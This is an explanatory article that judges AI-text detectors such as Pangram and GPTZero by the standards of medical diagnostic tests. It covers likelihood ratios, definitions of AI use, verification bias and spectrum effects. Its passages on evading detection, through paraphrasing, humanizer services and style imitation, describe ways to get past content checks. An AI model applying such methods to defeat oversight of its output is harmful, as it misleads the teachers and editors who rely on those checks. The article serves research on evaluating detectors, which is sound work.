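# Evaluating AI-Content Detectors by the Standards of Medical Diagnostic Tests

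## How AI-content detectors work and how medicine judges a test

An AI-content detector is a program that scores or labels a text or image as made by AI or by a person. Teachers use them to check student essays, and editors use them to check submissions. Most AI-generated text comes from large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which write by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

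When a teacher runs an essay through a detector, the score may not be the probability that AI wrote the essay. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists four things a display of "98% AI-generated" could mean: that probability, the share of sentences that look AI-like, a percentile within some reference collection, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), by the makers of the detector of that name, describes the same problem in any tool that sorts text only into human or AI, where a score of 50% could mean that AI certainly wrote half the text or that there is a 50% chance it wrote all of it.

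When a test comes back positive, a doctor faces the same question as the teacher, and medicine has an established way to answer it. The answer depends on how often the test catches the condition, how often it gives a false alarm, and how common the condition was among the people tested. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in getting accurate values for these three quantities.

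### What a text detector measures

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts text detectors into three families: token statistics, zero-shot methods and trained classifiers. Other surveys group them differently, and *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) lists several competing schemes. The three-way division is still useful because it groups detectors by what they compute.

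Token statistics came first. GLTR, the Giant Language model Test Room, dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. A language model goes through the text from left to right and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The detector then looks up the token that does come next. As *AEyeDE* (2026) describes it, GLTR uses the token's probability, its rank in the model's list of candidates (first choice, fortieth choice) and the entropy of the list, which measures how widely the model spread its probability. For a text of n tokens the simplest summary is the average log-likelihood:

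(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity, the term most popular accounts use, is the exponential of the negative of this average. A text has low perplexity when most of its words were probable. Language models favour probable words, so detectors treat low perplexity as evidence that a machine wrote the text. But people write predictably too. Schnell gives the examples of people working in a second language with a narrower vocabulary and people writing in technical fields that encourage standard phrasing.

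Zero-shot methods also start from a language model's probabilities, but they compare them with a baseline instead of taking them at face value. ("Zero-shot" means that nobody has trained the detector on labelled examples.) DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly altered copies of the text and computes

d = log p(original) − average of log p(altered copies)

*Sem-Detect* (2026) explains that the method relies on the observation that small changes tend to lower the log-probability of text the model itself generated, but do not consistently lower that of human text. Generated text sits near a local peak of probability, whereas changing a word in human text may well make it more probable. A large positive d therefore suggests that a machine wrote the text. Fast-DetectGPT obtains a similar quantity from a single run of the model, so it needs much less computation.

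Binoculars, another zero-shot method, uses two related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. This division corrects for unusual prompts. For example, a chatbot's story about a tax inspector who keeps bees will contain improbable words, so perplexity alone would make it look human. The cross-perplexity also rises, so the ratio stays low.

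To build a trained classifier, developers gather many texts with known labels and adjust the weights of a neural network until its output separates human texts from AI texts. They don't specify which features count, and the network may pick up formatting or topic along with style, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Emi and Spero (2024), of the detection company Pangram Labs, described a procedure called hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. They run a trained network over a large stock of human writing and collect the pieces it wrongly flags as AI. A language model then writes a counterpart to each piece, and the network trains again on both. This reduces false alarms in particular. According to the model card for a later version, Pangram also shifts the network's raw scores to reduce false alarms further.

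GPTZero is now also a trained classifier. Adam and colleagues describe a supervised network that classifies text as human, AI or mixed and also scores each sentence. But a June 2026 comparison of detectors by the research group Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", meaning how much the perplexity varies across a text. The developers' own paper is the better authority on this, and the mismatch is a reminder that a product's method can change completely while its name stays the same.

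A newer approach, outside the three families, is to ask a general-purpose language model who wrote the text. This worked badly until recently. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same short instructions. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% on the same 860 documents. On a larger set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as did the trained detector Pangram 4.1. Out of 9,687 human documents in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none, a difference too small to rank them by. One co-author works at Pangram Labs, though the result hardly favours the company's product, since a general model with no special training roughly equalled it.

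Image detectors have to work differently because a picture has no words whose probabilities a language model could score. Most are neural networks trained on photographs and generated pictures. They detect traces such as the regular patterns a generator leaves when it enlarges an image from a coarse internal version, or the absence of camera sensor noise. Some methods instead pass the picture through an image generator and measure how closely the output matches the original, on the theory that a generator reproduces machine-made pictures more accurately than photographs. Many of these traces are faint, and resizing or compressing a file can damage them without visibly changing the picture.

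### The terms of a diagnostic study

Medicine has more exact terms for evaluating tests than detector companies use. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, defines three that every such study needs. The index test is the test being evaluated. The target condition is what the test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and it should be called a "gold standard" only if it is error-free.

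For a detector, the index test is one named version at a stated setting, because companies can update their detectors without notice. Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero's model of 11 May 2026 and Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2, each at its default setting. The target condition might be "text written entirely by AI" or "any use of AI". If a student writes an essay and has a chatbot correct the grammar, the essay meets only the second definition. The reference standard is harder to supply than in much of medicine, because a finished essay contains no equivalent of the tissue a pathologist can examine from a suspected tumour. Researchers therefore usually generate the AI texts themselves and take the human ones from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

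### One thousand essays

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and students wrote the other 900. The prevalence, or base rate, of AI essays is 10%. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the AI essays, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of the student essays unflagged.

The numbers are invented but plausible. When Epoch AI had language models imitate a particular author's style, Pangram and GPTZero each caught about 90% of the imitations. Both *AEyeDE* and Adam and colleagues compare detectors at a false positive rate of 1%.

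| | AI wrote it | A student wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 99 |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 891 (true negatives) | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated within each column. Sensitivity is 90/100 and specificity is 891/900. Their complements are the false negative rate, 10/100 or 10%, and the false positive rate, 9/900 or 1%. Each figure is the proportion of texts actually written by AI, or actually written by humans, that the detector classifies correctly or incorrectly.

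A teacher and a doctor both have the opposite problem. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria*, a study of malaria tests, observes that anyone who already knew who had the disease would not need the test. The teacher needs the proportions along the rows. Of the 99 flagged essays, AI wrote 90, so the positive predictive value is 90/99, or 90.9%. Of the 901 unflagged essays, students wrote 891, so the negative predictive value is 891/901, or 98.9%.

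So a flag in this class means about a 91% chance that AI wrote the essay, because 9 of the 99 flags (about 9%) fall on honest students. A reader who hears "a 1% false positive rate" will easily assume the chance is 99%, but that rate is the share of honest students whom the detector flags. The share of flags that fall on honest students changes with prevalence, even when the detector stays the same.

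### From prior odds to an answer

Bayes' rule makes the dependence on prevalence explicit, and it is simplest in odds. If the probability of something is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a given result occurs among AI essays as among human ones. For a flag, it is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, 0.90/0.01, or 90. For the absence of a flag, it is the false negative rate divided by specificity, 0.10/0.99, or about 0.10. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result carried no information.

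In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies them by 90, giving odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 10/11 (90.9%), as in the table. No flag multiplies the original odds by about 0.10, giving a probability of 1.1%, which matches the 10 misses among 901 unflagged essays.

This form is useful because it separates what the detector contributes from what the teacher knew beforehand. Doctors call that earlier knowledge the pre-test probability. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, gives the example of a common form of glaucoma that affects about 2.5% of people over 40 in southern India. A patient of that age at a general eye clinic there has a pre-test probability of 2.5% before anyone takes a history or examines the eyes. The class-wide 10% for the essay is only a starting point of this kind, and a teacher who has watched the student write three drafts should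 start well below it.

By a common rule of thumb, likelihood ratios above 10 or below 0.1 produce large and often conclusive shifts in probability. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* applies this rule to laboratory tests for a grapevine disease. In the example, the ratio for a flag is far above 10, and the ratio for a negative result is almost exactly 0.1. Some companies' figures imply much larger ratios for a flag. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that, in the company's own benchmarks, Pangram 4 catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of about 24,000. A ratio that large would settle nearly any individual case if it held for the kind of essay the teacher is judging, but a company benchmark cannot establish that it does.

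### Why "99% accurate" says so little

Overall accuracy is the share of all items that a detector gets right. In the example it is (90 + 891)/1,000, or 98.1%. This figure combines two kinds of error that harm very different people. Geng and Poibeau illustrate this with a detector that is 85% accurate. It is wrong 15% of the time, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many of those errors are false accusations.

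A worse problem is that when AI use is rare, a program that never flags anything can be more accurate than a working detector. Suppose that AI wrote only 10 of the 1,000 essays. The program that never flags anything would be right about the other 990, for an accuracy of 99%. The detector from the example would catch 9 of the 10 but wrongly flag about 10 students, for an accuracy of 98.9%.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, but they describe a detector at only one threshold, the score above which it flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more AI essays but also wrongly flags more students. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it in one number, the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human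 one. A detector that scores items at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups completely has an AUC of 1.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless when false positives must be rare. For example, a detector that scores 5% of human essays above every AI essay, and the other 95% below every AI essay, has an AUC of 0.95. But any threshold that keeps its false positive rate below 5% misses every AI essay, because the highest scores all went to human essays. This is why evaluations often report sensitivity at a fixed, low false positive rate alongside the AUC.

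No choice of threshold removes both kinds of error as long as people and machines sometimes produce the same text. Schnell states the limit exactly. Let P_H(x) be the probability that the human source produces text x, let P_A(x) be the same for the AI source, and suppose that the two sources are equally likely beforehand. Even a detector that knew both distributions perfectly would have an average error of

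½ × [1 − TV], where TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(x) − P_A(x)|

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and the best detector is then no better than a coin toss. It is 1 only when no text could come from both sources. By the same reasoning, certainty that AI wrote a particular essay would require that no person could have written it, which is hard to claim about ordinary prose. The formula implies that no program can recover information that the words do not contain. Detection can still work when the distributions overlap very little, as may be the case for long texts. The error rates that Desai and colleagues measured suggest that this is often true of unedited AI prose.

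### Reporting standards, and authors who know about the test

Medicine wrote rules for studies of tests because methodologically weak studies are more likely than rigorous ones to overestimate accuracy, according to evidence cited in *Checklists to improve the quality of the orthopaedic literature*. For example, a study that draws all its disease-free participants from healthy volunteers doesn't include people with similar symptoms and a different illness. Published reports often left out how the researchers had found their patients, so readers could not tell whether a study had this flaw. The first STARD checklist appeared in two dozen journals in 2003, and the 2015 revision has 30 items. Progress has been slow, with evaluations finding that reports included only 1.4 more items on average after the first version. Newer tools include STARD-AI, for AI-based tests, and QUADAS-3, for appraising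 published studies. All of these rules rest on a finding that Bossuyt and colleagues call well established, that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, the patients and the definition of the reference standard.

That finding carries over to detectors directly. The comparison with disease is weakest in another respect, because writers can change what they do to avoid detection. Tumours cannot do this, and although viruses sometimes mutate so that a test misses them, they do so by chance. Doping control in sport, where some of the people tested are trying to defeat the test, is probably a closer comparison for AI detection than oncology is.

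AI text can be made harder to detect with little effort. Adam and colleagues train GPTZero against four levels of evasion: asking the chatbot to rephrase its output (sometimes by translating it through up to four languages), dedicated paraphrasing models, commercial "humanizer" services, and attacks by someone with access to the detector's code and weights. When Epoch AI simply asked three language models for a text, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 2 of the 297 results. When the same models first saw five passages by a real author and had to imitate the style, the detectors missed 30, 32 and 53 out of 297.

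Honest writers who read a lot of AI prose may start to write like it, and Geng and Poibeau expect this to narrow the gap between human and machine writing. Deliberate evasion lowers a detector's sensitivity, but this slower change could lower its specificity, because the detector would mistake more human writing for AI writing.

If enough AI users in the thousand-essay class learn to disguise their essays, sensitivity might fall from 90% to 50%. The detector would then flag 50 AI essays and miss 50. It would still wrongly flag 9 students, so the positive predictive value would fall from 90.9% to 84.7%. The share of unflagged essays that are AI-written would rise from 1.1% to 5.3%.

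## What counts as AI-made, and how the true answer is established

The table of a thousand essays put every essay in one of two columns, written by AI or written by a student, but many real essays fit neither. For example, a student may write five bullet points and have a chatbot turn them into paragraphs. Before counting a detector's errors, evaluators have to decide which column such essays go in, and then find out how each essay was written. Both steps can change the measured error rates a great deal, even when the detector and the texts stay the same.

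### Wholly AI-written, AI-edited, or any AI use

The narrowest target condition in common use is text written entirely by AI. A wider one also includes text that a person drafted and AI then edited or rewrote. The widest includes any use of AI, even to correct punctuation. Institutional rules vary in the same way. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of rule for people who review scientific conference papers. In 2025, ICML, a machine learning conference, banned all use of language models in reviewing. ICLR, another machine learning conference, let its 2026 reviewers use them to polish wording as long as the content was the reviewer's own.

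Detector scores can't establish how much AI involvement makes a text AI-made. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, took the introductions of 30 journal articles that predate ChatGPT and had GPT-4o produce four more versions of each. ZeroGPT, a free detector, gave the originals an average score of 6.5 out of 100. The average was 20.2 after a spelling and punctuation check, 43.1 after a heavier edit, 89.9 for text written from the authors' points in bullet form, and 92.5 for text written from the title alone. Grammarly's detector gave the heavier edit only 11.5. Whether that edit should count as AI-made depends on the rule the author was supposed to follow.

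### The same texts under different definitions

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the choice matters. They found five definitions of AI text in the research literature, which they call notions, and added two of their own:

- Document-level: the whole text counts as AI if AI supplied more than some share of its tokens.
- Boundary-level: the text alternates between a fixed number of human and AI passages, and the detector has to find the joins.
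- Sentence-level: each sentence gets its own label.
- Intent-based: an AI sentence counts only if the writer's request broke the rules, for instance by asking for an argument when the rules allow only polishing.
- Content-based (new): an AI sentence counts only if what it contributes is forbidden, such as a key idea.
- Membership-based: a passage counts as AI if its phrases do not occur in a reference collection of human writing, whoever actually wrote it.
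- Authorship-based (new): the same comparison, made against the named author's earlier work.

To compare these notions, they needed texts whose whole history they knew, so they had 99 people write in an editor with a built-in language model. The editor logged every change, prompt and response. After removing texts with long passages pasted from elsewhere, they had 362 left, about three quarters of them written jointly with the model. They then labelled the same texts under each notion and recounted the false positives. They did not test the commercial detectors on the boundary-level notion, and most participants had written too little unaided text for the authorship-based one.

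| Notion | What counted as AI | Pangram false positive rate | GPTZero false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level | A text with at least half its tokens from AI | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| Sentence-level | A sentence with at least half its tokens from AI | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Membership-based | Word pairs absent from the human texts | 41.9% | 37.1% |
| Content-based | An AI sentence that answers the prompt or supplies a key idea | 56.1% | 50.0% |
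| Intent-based | An AI sentence that came from anything except a polishing request | 60.1% | 54.3% |

The sentence-level and intent-based rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same sentences and detector verdicts, and differ only in the labels. A sentence that the model polished on request counts as AI under the sentence-level labels, but as permissible, and therefore human, under the intent-based ones. Switching to the intent-based labels nearly doubles Pangram's false positive rate and triples GPTZero's.

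The table is good evidence about the effect of definitions but poor evidence about false accusations, because its rates are not the risk to someone who writes without AI. Dycke and colleagues counted an error whenever GPTZero gave no verdict on a sentence, and they treated a "mixed" verdict as "AI". If AI supplied 30% of a text, the text counts as human at document level, so an accurate verdict of "mixed" counts as a false positive.

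Even under the document-level notion, researchers must choose what share of AI tokens makes a text "AI", and they often leave it unstated. In two established test collections, Dycke and colleagues found documents labelled "AI" that, by their reconstruction, retained no AI tokens. They also tried different cut-offs for this share on a simple detector based on average log-likelihood. Between cut-offs of 10% and 50%, its F1 score (which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1) varied by 0.07 on one collection and by as much as 0.8 on another.

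### One flag, two readings

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three more versions of each abstract. It rewrote the abstract without seeing the article, rewrote it with the full article available, and wrote a new abstract from the article. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored the originals and the Gemini versions, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag.

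| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| AI rewrite of the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| AI rewrite using the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Any flag on an original from 2013–2015 would have been a false positive, and there were none. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because nobody knows which of those authors used AI. The figures of 14.9% and 8.9% are therefore flag rates, and Karr and colleagues avoid calling them false positive rates. They do take the differences between fields as a sign that detectors behave unevenly. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts, and across the sample higher scores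 went with long words and academic vocabulary. But neither detector flagged any theology or political science abstracts from the earlier period, so the traditional vocabulary of those fields can't be the whole explanation. The same pattern would appear if recent theology authors used AI more than chemists did, or if they had changed how they write.

The same flag can be a success or an error, depending on the target condition. Pangram flagged 197 of the 306 older abstracts after Gemini had rewritten them from the abstract alone. If the target condition is text that AI worded, those 197 flags are correct, the other 109 abstracts are misses, and the sensitivity is 64.4%. If the target condition is text that AI wrote from scratch, all 197 flags are errors, because researchers did the work and drafted the original abstracts. Karr and colleagues set out both readings and warn against mixing figures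 from the two as though they came from a single table.

How far these figures apply to ordinary editing depends on how Gemini changed the text. Karr and colleagues call its rewrites "light" and use them to represent help that guidelines allow. But they asked Gemini for an abstract that would "sound better and more human-like". That is a request for new wording, which goes further than a student having a chatbot correct spelling.

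Saha and colleagues tested more restrained editing and got far lower rates. They took peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, told several language models to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram 3.0 labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. When the prompts were looser, for example by including the paper under review or not telling the model to preserve the content, the models sometimes added new points, and Pangram's figure rose to around 20%. Different definitions of editing therefore probably explain part of the gap between 3% and the 64–80% that Karr and colleagues found for Pangram. Some of the gap may also come from scoring, since Saha and colleagues counted only outright "AI" verdicts. Light editing can still produce very high rates with another detector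 or language. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) found that Originality.ai flagged 8% of Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier, and 88% after light polishing by either of two models. Tools built to evade detectors can remove most of the flags, which complicates all of these figures.

Which detector looks better can also depend on the definition. Under a rule that allows polishing, Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flag nearly the same share of polished reviews, 3.1% and 3.4%. Under a total ban, every polished review is a violation, and a "mixed" verdict is enough to catch it. Pangram would then miss 74.7% of the polished reviews by labelling them human, while GPTZero would miss only 10.5%. GPTZero therefore looks much better at enforcing a ban, although it also labelled 1% of the wholly human reviews "AI",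 compared with none for Pangram.

### Sources of the true answer

After defining the target condition, the evaluator needs a reference standard to establish which texts meet it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI tests for inflammation at the root of a tooth, separates three properties that people often confuse. A standard is independent if whoever applied it had no access to the material the test used. It is accurate if it comes close to the truth. It has construct validity if it labels what the test claims to detect. For example, a specialist's careful reading of an X-ray may be a good standard for a shadow on the image but a poor one for disease in the tissue.

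Text from before ChatGPT does well on independence and accuracy. It is a negative control, a sample known to lack the target condition, so every flag on it is a false positive. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one, a rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval 0.0005% to 0.11%). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested detectors on applications to an American master's program from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged an average of 0.3% of applicants and GPTZero 0.8%. These rates are higher if "mixed" verdicts count as AI.

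Old text can't be used to measure sensitivity, since it contains no AI writing. It may also understate a detector's false positive rate if the detector was trained on it. Saha and colleagues point out that Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on the public reviews in their test. This matters particularly for Pangram, whose developers retrain it on human texts that it has wrongly flagged. Saha and colleagues doubt that this explains Pangram's perfect result on human reviews, but they base that doubt on a low false positive rate reported by the company itself. The admissions essays are better evidence, since a university's application files are unlikely to be in anyone's training data. But if people have begun to write more like chatbots, a detector's false positive rate on any human prose from 2015 will understate its rate on human prose from 2026.

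When researchers generate text for a study, they know that AI wrote it, so they can measure sensitivity, but the text may not resemble what people actually submit. In the logged texts that Dycke and colleagues collected, authorship switched between person and model about 23 times per text on average. One synthetic collection averaged fewer than three switches and another about 50. A detector could do well on either synthetic collection and still do badly on text people write with AI.

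Writing under observation is the most informative standard for mixed text, because a log can show where each word came from. Provenance records in some picture files serve a similar purpose. But observing writers is slow and expensive. Participants in the logged study had about ten minutes per text and used a special editor without the usual chat window. The researchers had to exclude 90 of their 452 texts because of the rule against pasting, and that rule would not have stopped someone from retyping an answer from a phone. Dycke and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory conditions affect how people write and how they use a model.

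### Asking the authors

Asking people whether they used AI is much easier, but those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to lie. From 2023, applicants to the program that Isley and colleagues studied had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as primarily AI-written for 56% of applicants. If the signed statements were the reference standard, all of those flags would be errors, and the false positive rate would have risen from under 1% to 56% in a few years. It is far more likely that many applicants signed false statements.

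Methodologists call this problem imperfect-reference bias, in which errors in the standard appear as errors in the test. Suppose that in the thousand-essay class, only 40 of the 100 students who used AI admit it. The detector still flags 90% of the AI essays and 1% of the others. It flags 36 of the 40 students who admit using AI, so the measured sensitivity is still correct at 90%. But the 960 who deny it include 60 who used AI, and the detector flags 54 of those as well as 9 honest students. The measured false positive rate is therefore 63/960, or 6.6%, when the real rate is 1%.

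The bias can also inflate a detector's measured sensitivity. If the students who admit using AI are mainly those who used it heavily, their essays will be easier to detect. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes methods for correcting such estimates. The evaluator must know the sensitivity and specificity of the reference standard, and must assume that its errors are unrelated to the test's errors among cases with the same true condition. When the reference standard is student confessions, its sensitivity and specificity are usually unknown, and the assumption is doubtful because light use of AI is both easier to deny and harder to detect.

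### When the flag helps decide the truth

When a misconduct panel's finding serves as the standard for judging a detector, the detector is often partly being compared with itself, because its flag was part of the panel's evidence. Medicine calls this incorporation bias, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes both sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. If a panel convicted every flagged student and cleared everyone else, any detector would get a perfect score, even one that flagged essays at random.

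The same fault occurs outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticizes three studies of how well police officers can recognize drivers impaired by drugs. In all three, a field sobriety test was both the test being evaluated and the standard for deciding who was impaired.

A panel is likely to rely on the flag because people are not very good at recognizing AI prose unaided. When Cheng and colleagues asked five researchers to sort introductions into the five levels of AI use, the researchers were right 19% of the time, and guessing would give 20%. The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did better, with an AUC of 0.70, but that figure measures how well they agreed with GPTZero, whose verdicts had served as the true answers. A flag can also prompt the panel to search that student's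 work harder for other signs of AI, an effect radiologists call diagnostic review bias.

One remedy is to have the panel judge twice. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a trial of bowel scans, describes panels that form an opinion without the test result, then see it and make a final decision. A misconduct panel could likewise judge from drafts, version history and an interview before seeing the detector's result, and an evaluator could use that first opinion as the reference standard. Judging twice takes time, and the METRIC researchers rejected the method as impractical for a trial of their size. Without the test result, the panel may also have too little evidence to decide correctly.

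### When only flagged students are investigated

Even a panel that always reached the truth would give misleading figures if it judged only some of the cases. Men usually have a prostate biopsy only after a blood test shows a high level of a protein called PSA, so doctors learn little about cancer in men with low levels. Schools create the same problem, called partial verification bias, when they investigate only flagged students. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that if the evaluator drops the unverified cases, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low.

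In the original thousand-essay class, the detector flags 90 AI essays and 9 student essays, and it leaves 10 AI essays and 891 student essays unflagged. Suppose the school investigates every flagged essay and a random tenth of the unflagged ones, and always correctly determines whether AI or a student wrote each essay it investigates.

| Investigated essays | AI wrote it | A student wrote it |
|---|---|---|
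| Flagged (all investigated) | 90 | 9 |
| Not flagged (one in ten investigated) | 1 | 89 |

Among the investigated essays, sensitivity appears to be 90/91, or 98.9%, when it is really 90%. Specificity appears to be 89/98, or 90.8%, when it is really 99%. The positive predictive value is correct at 90/99, because the school checked every flag. A school can therefore learn from its own cases how often a flag is right and still not know how much AI writing the detector misses.

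Many schools will instead treat every unflagged student as honest without checking. They then judge flagged and unflagged essays by different reference standards, which medicine calls differential verification. The school knows about only the 90 AI essays that the detector flagged, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. It counts the 10 AI essays that the detector missed as honest, which barely affects the specificity.

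If the school chose at random which unflagged essays to check, it can correct for partial verification by giving those essays more weight, using the standard method proposed by Begg and Greenes. Each unflagged essay that the school checked stands for ten, so the single AI essay among them counts as 10 misses, and the estimated sensitivity returns to 90%. But that estimate depends on one essay. If the sample had happened to contain no AI essays, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%, and with two it would be 82%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that such corrections become unreliable when a test misses few cases. The correction also fails if teachers choose to check the unflagged essays that look suspicious. To measure sensitivity from its own cases, a school would have to investigate a large random sample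 of students whom nobody suspects.

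## How test samples are chosen and how large they must be

After deciding what counts as AI-made and how to establish it, an evaluator still has to choose the texts to test. A detector that separates magazine essays from raw chatbot output may do much worse on the mix of texts a university receives. The sample also has to be large enough, because a detector that makes no errors on ten texts may still make dozens on a thousand.

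### Separate samples and consecutive series

Most detector studies take human texts from one place and AI texts from another, and leave out the cases in between. Medicine calls this a case-control, or two-gate, design. *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, a collection of conference abstracts, describes the medical version, in which researchers measure sensitivity in people with confirmed disease and specificity in people with no identifiable disease. The alternative is a consecutive series, in which researchers test everyone who comes to a clinic with the relevant complaint, before anyone knows who is ill. For a detector, that would mean testing every essay submitted to a course in one term, including those a chatbot corrected and those by students who write stiffly.

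Case-control samples tend to make a test look more accurate than it is because they leave out the hard cases. The patients are often the sickest, which inflates sensitivity, and the controls are often the healthiest, which inflates specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold compared with cohort designs, which recruit patients and controls together. This ratio is the likelihood ratio for a positive result divided by the one for a negative result. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 81. A third of that is 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each.

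This inflation doesn't always occur. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies, then excluded the four whose controls were not suspected of having the disease. Sensitivity in the remaining five was 80% and specificity was 99%, about the same as before, although the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%. Case-control studies are also cheap, and sometimes they are the only practical choice for a rare condition.

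Consecutive series are uncommon even in medicine. *Vibration Perception Threshold as a Method for Detecting Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* reviewed 18 studies of a test for nerve damage, and only one reported recruiting patients consecutively. Consecutive series are harder still for detector researchers to use, because nobody knows whether a person or an AI wrote the essays now arriving. Researchers can measure specificity on an old series instead, such as the early applications that Isley and colleagues tested, but no comparable series exists for sensitivity. GPTZero gave its strictest verdict ("AI", with high confidence) to 0.1% of the individual essays in those applications in 2020 and 2021 and 0.3% in 2022. Pangram gave its "AI" verdict to no more than 0.1% in any year.

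### The spectrum effect

In medicine, a spectrum effect is a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity that occurs because the cases have become easier or harder to classify. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. They explain that the effect arises because many diseases are matters of degree. A small measurement error can misclassify someone whose true blood sugar is just above the cut-off for diabetes, but not someone far above it. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many people in the sample are near the cut-off.

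They simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In the first, the underlying measurement had a single peak, so many people were close to the cut-off, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the second, the sick and the healthy formed two separate peaks, and the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%.

Their hypothetical Dr B is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. A case-control study, with patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, so a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which reduces the chance to 50%. Dr B might prescribe antibiotics at 78% but hesitate at 50%. Adjusting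 for prevalence doesn't remove the discrepancy, because both calculations already use the correct 10%.

Human writing also spans a spectrum, and detectors falsely flag some kinds more often than others. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of an openly available Pangram model so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. When they ran it on randomly sampled web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false positives tended to come from the same websites, which suggests that the model was often reacting to a site's template rather than its prose. A benchmark of clean human passages contains few such pages.

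### Epoch AI's evaluation

Epoch AI ran a case-control test in June 2026 that also varied the difficulty of the AI cases, so it directly measured a spectrum effect. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 well-known writers, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. A coding agent (an AI program that does software tasks) chose the writers, copied the passages from archived sources from before 2022, and checked them against the originals.

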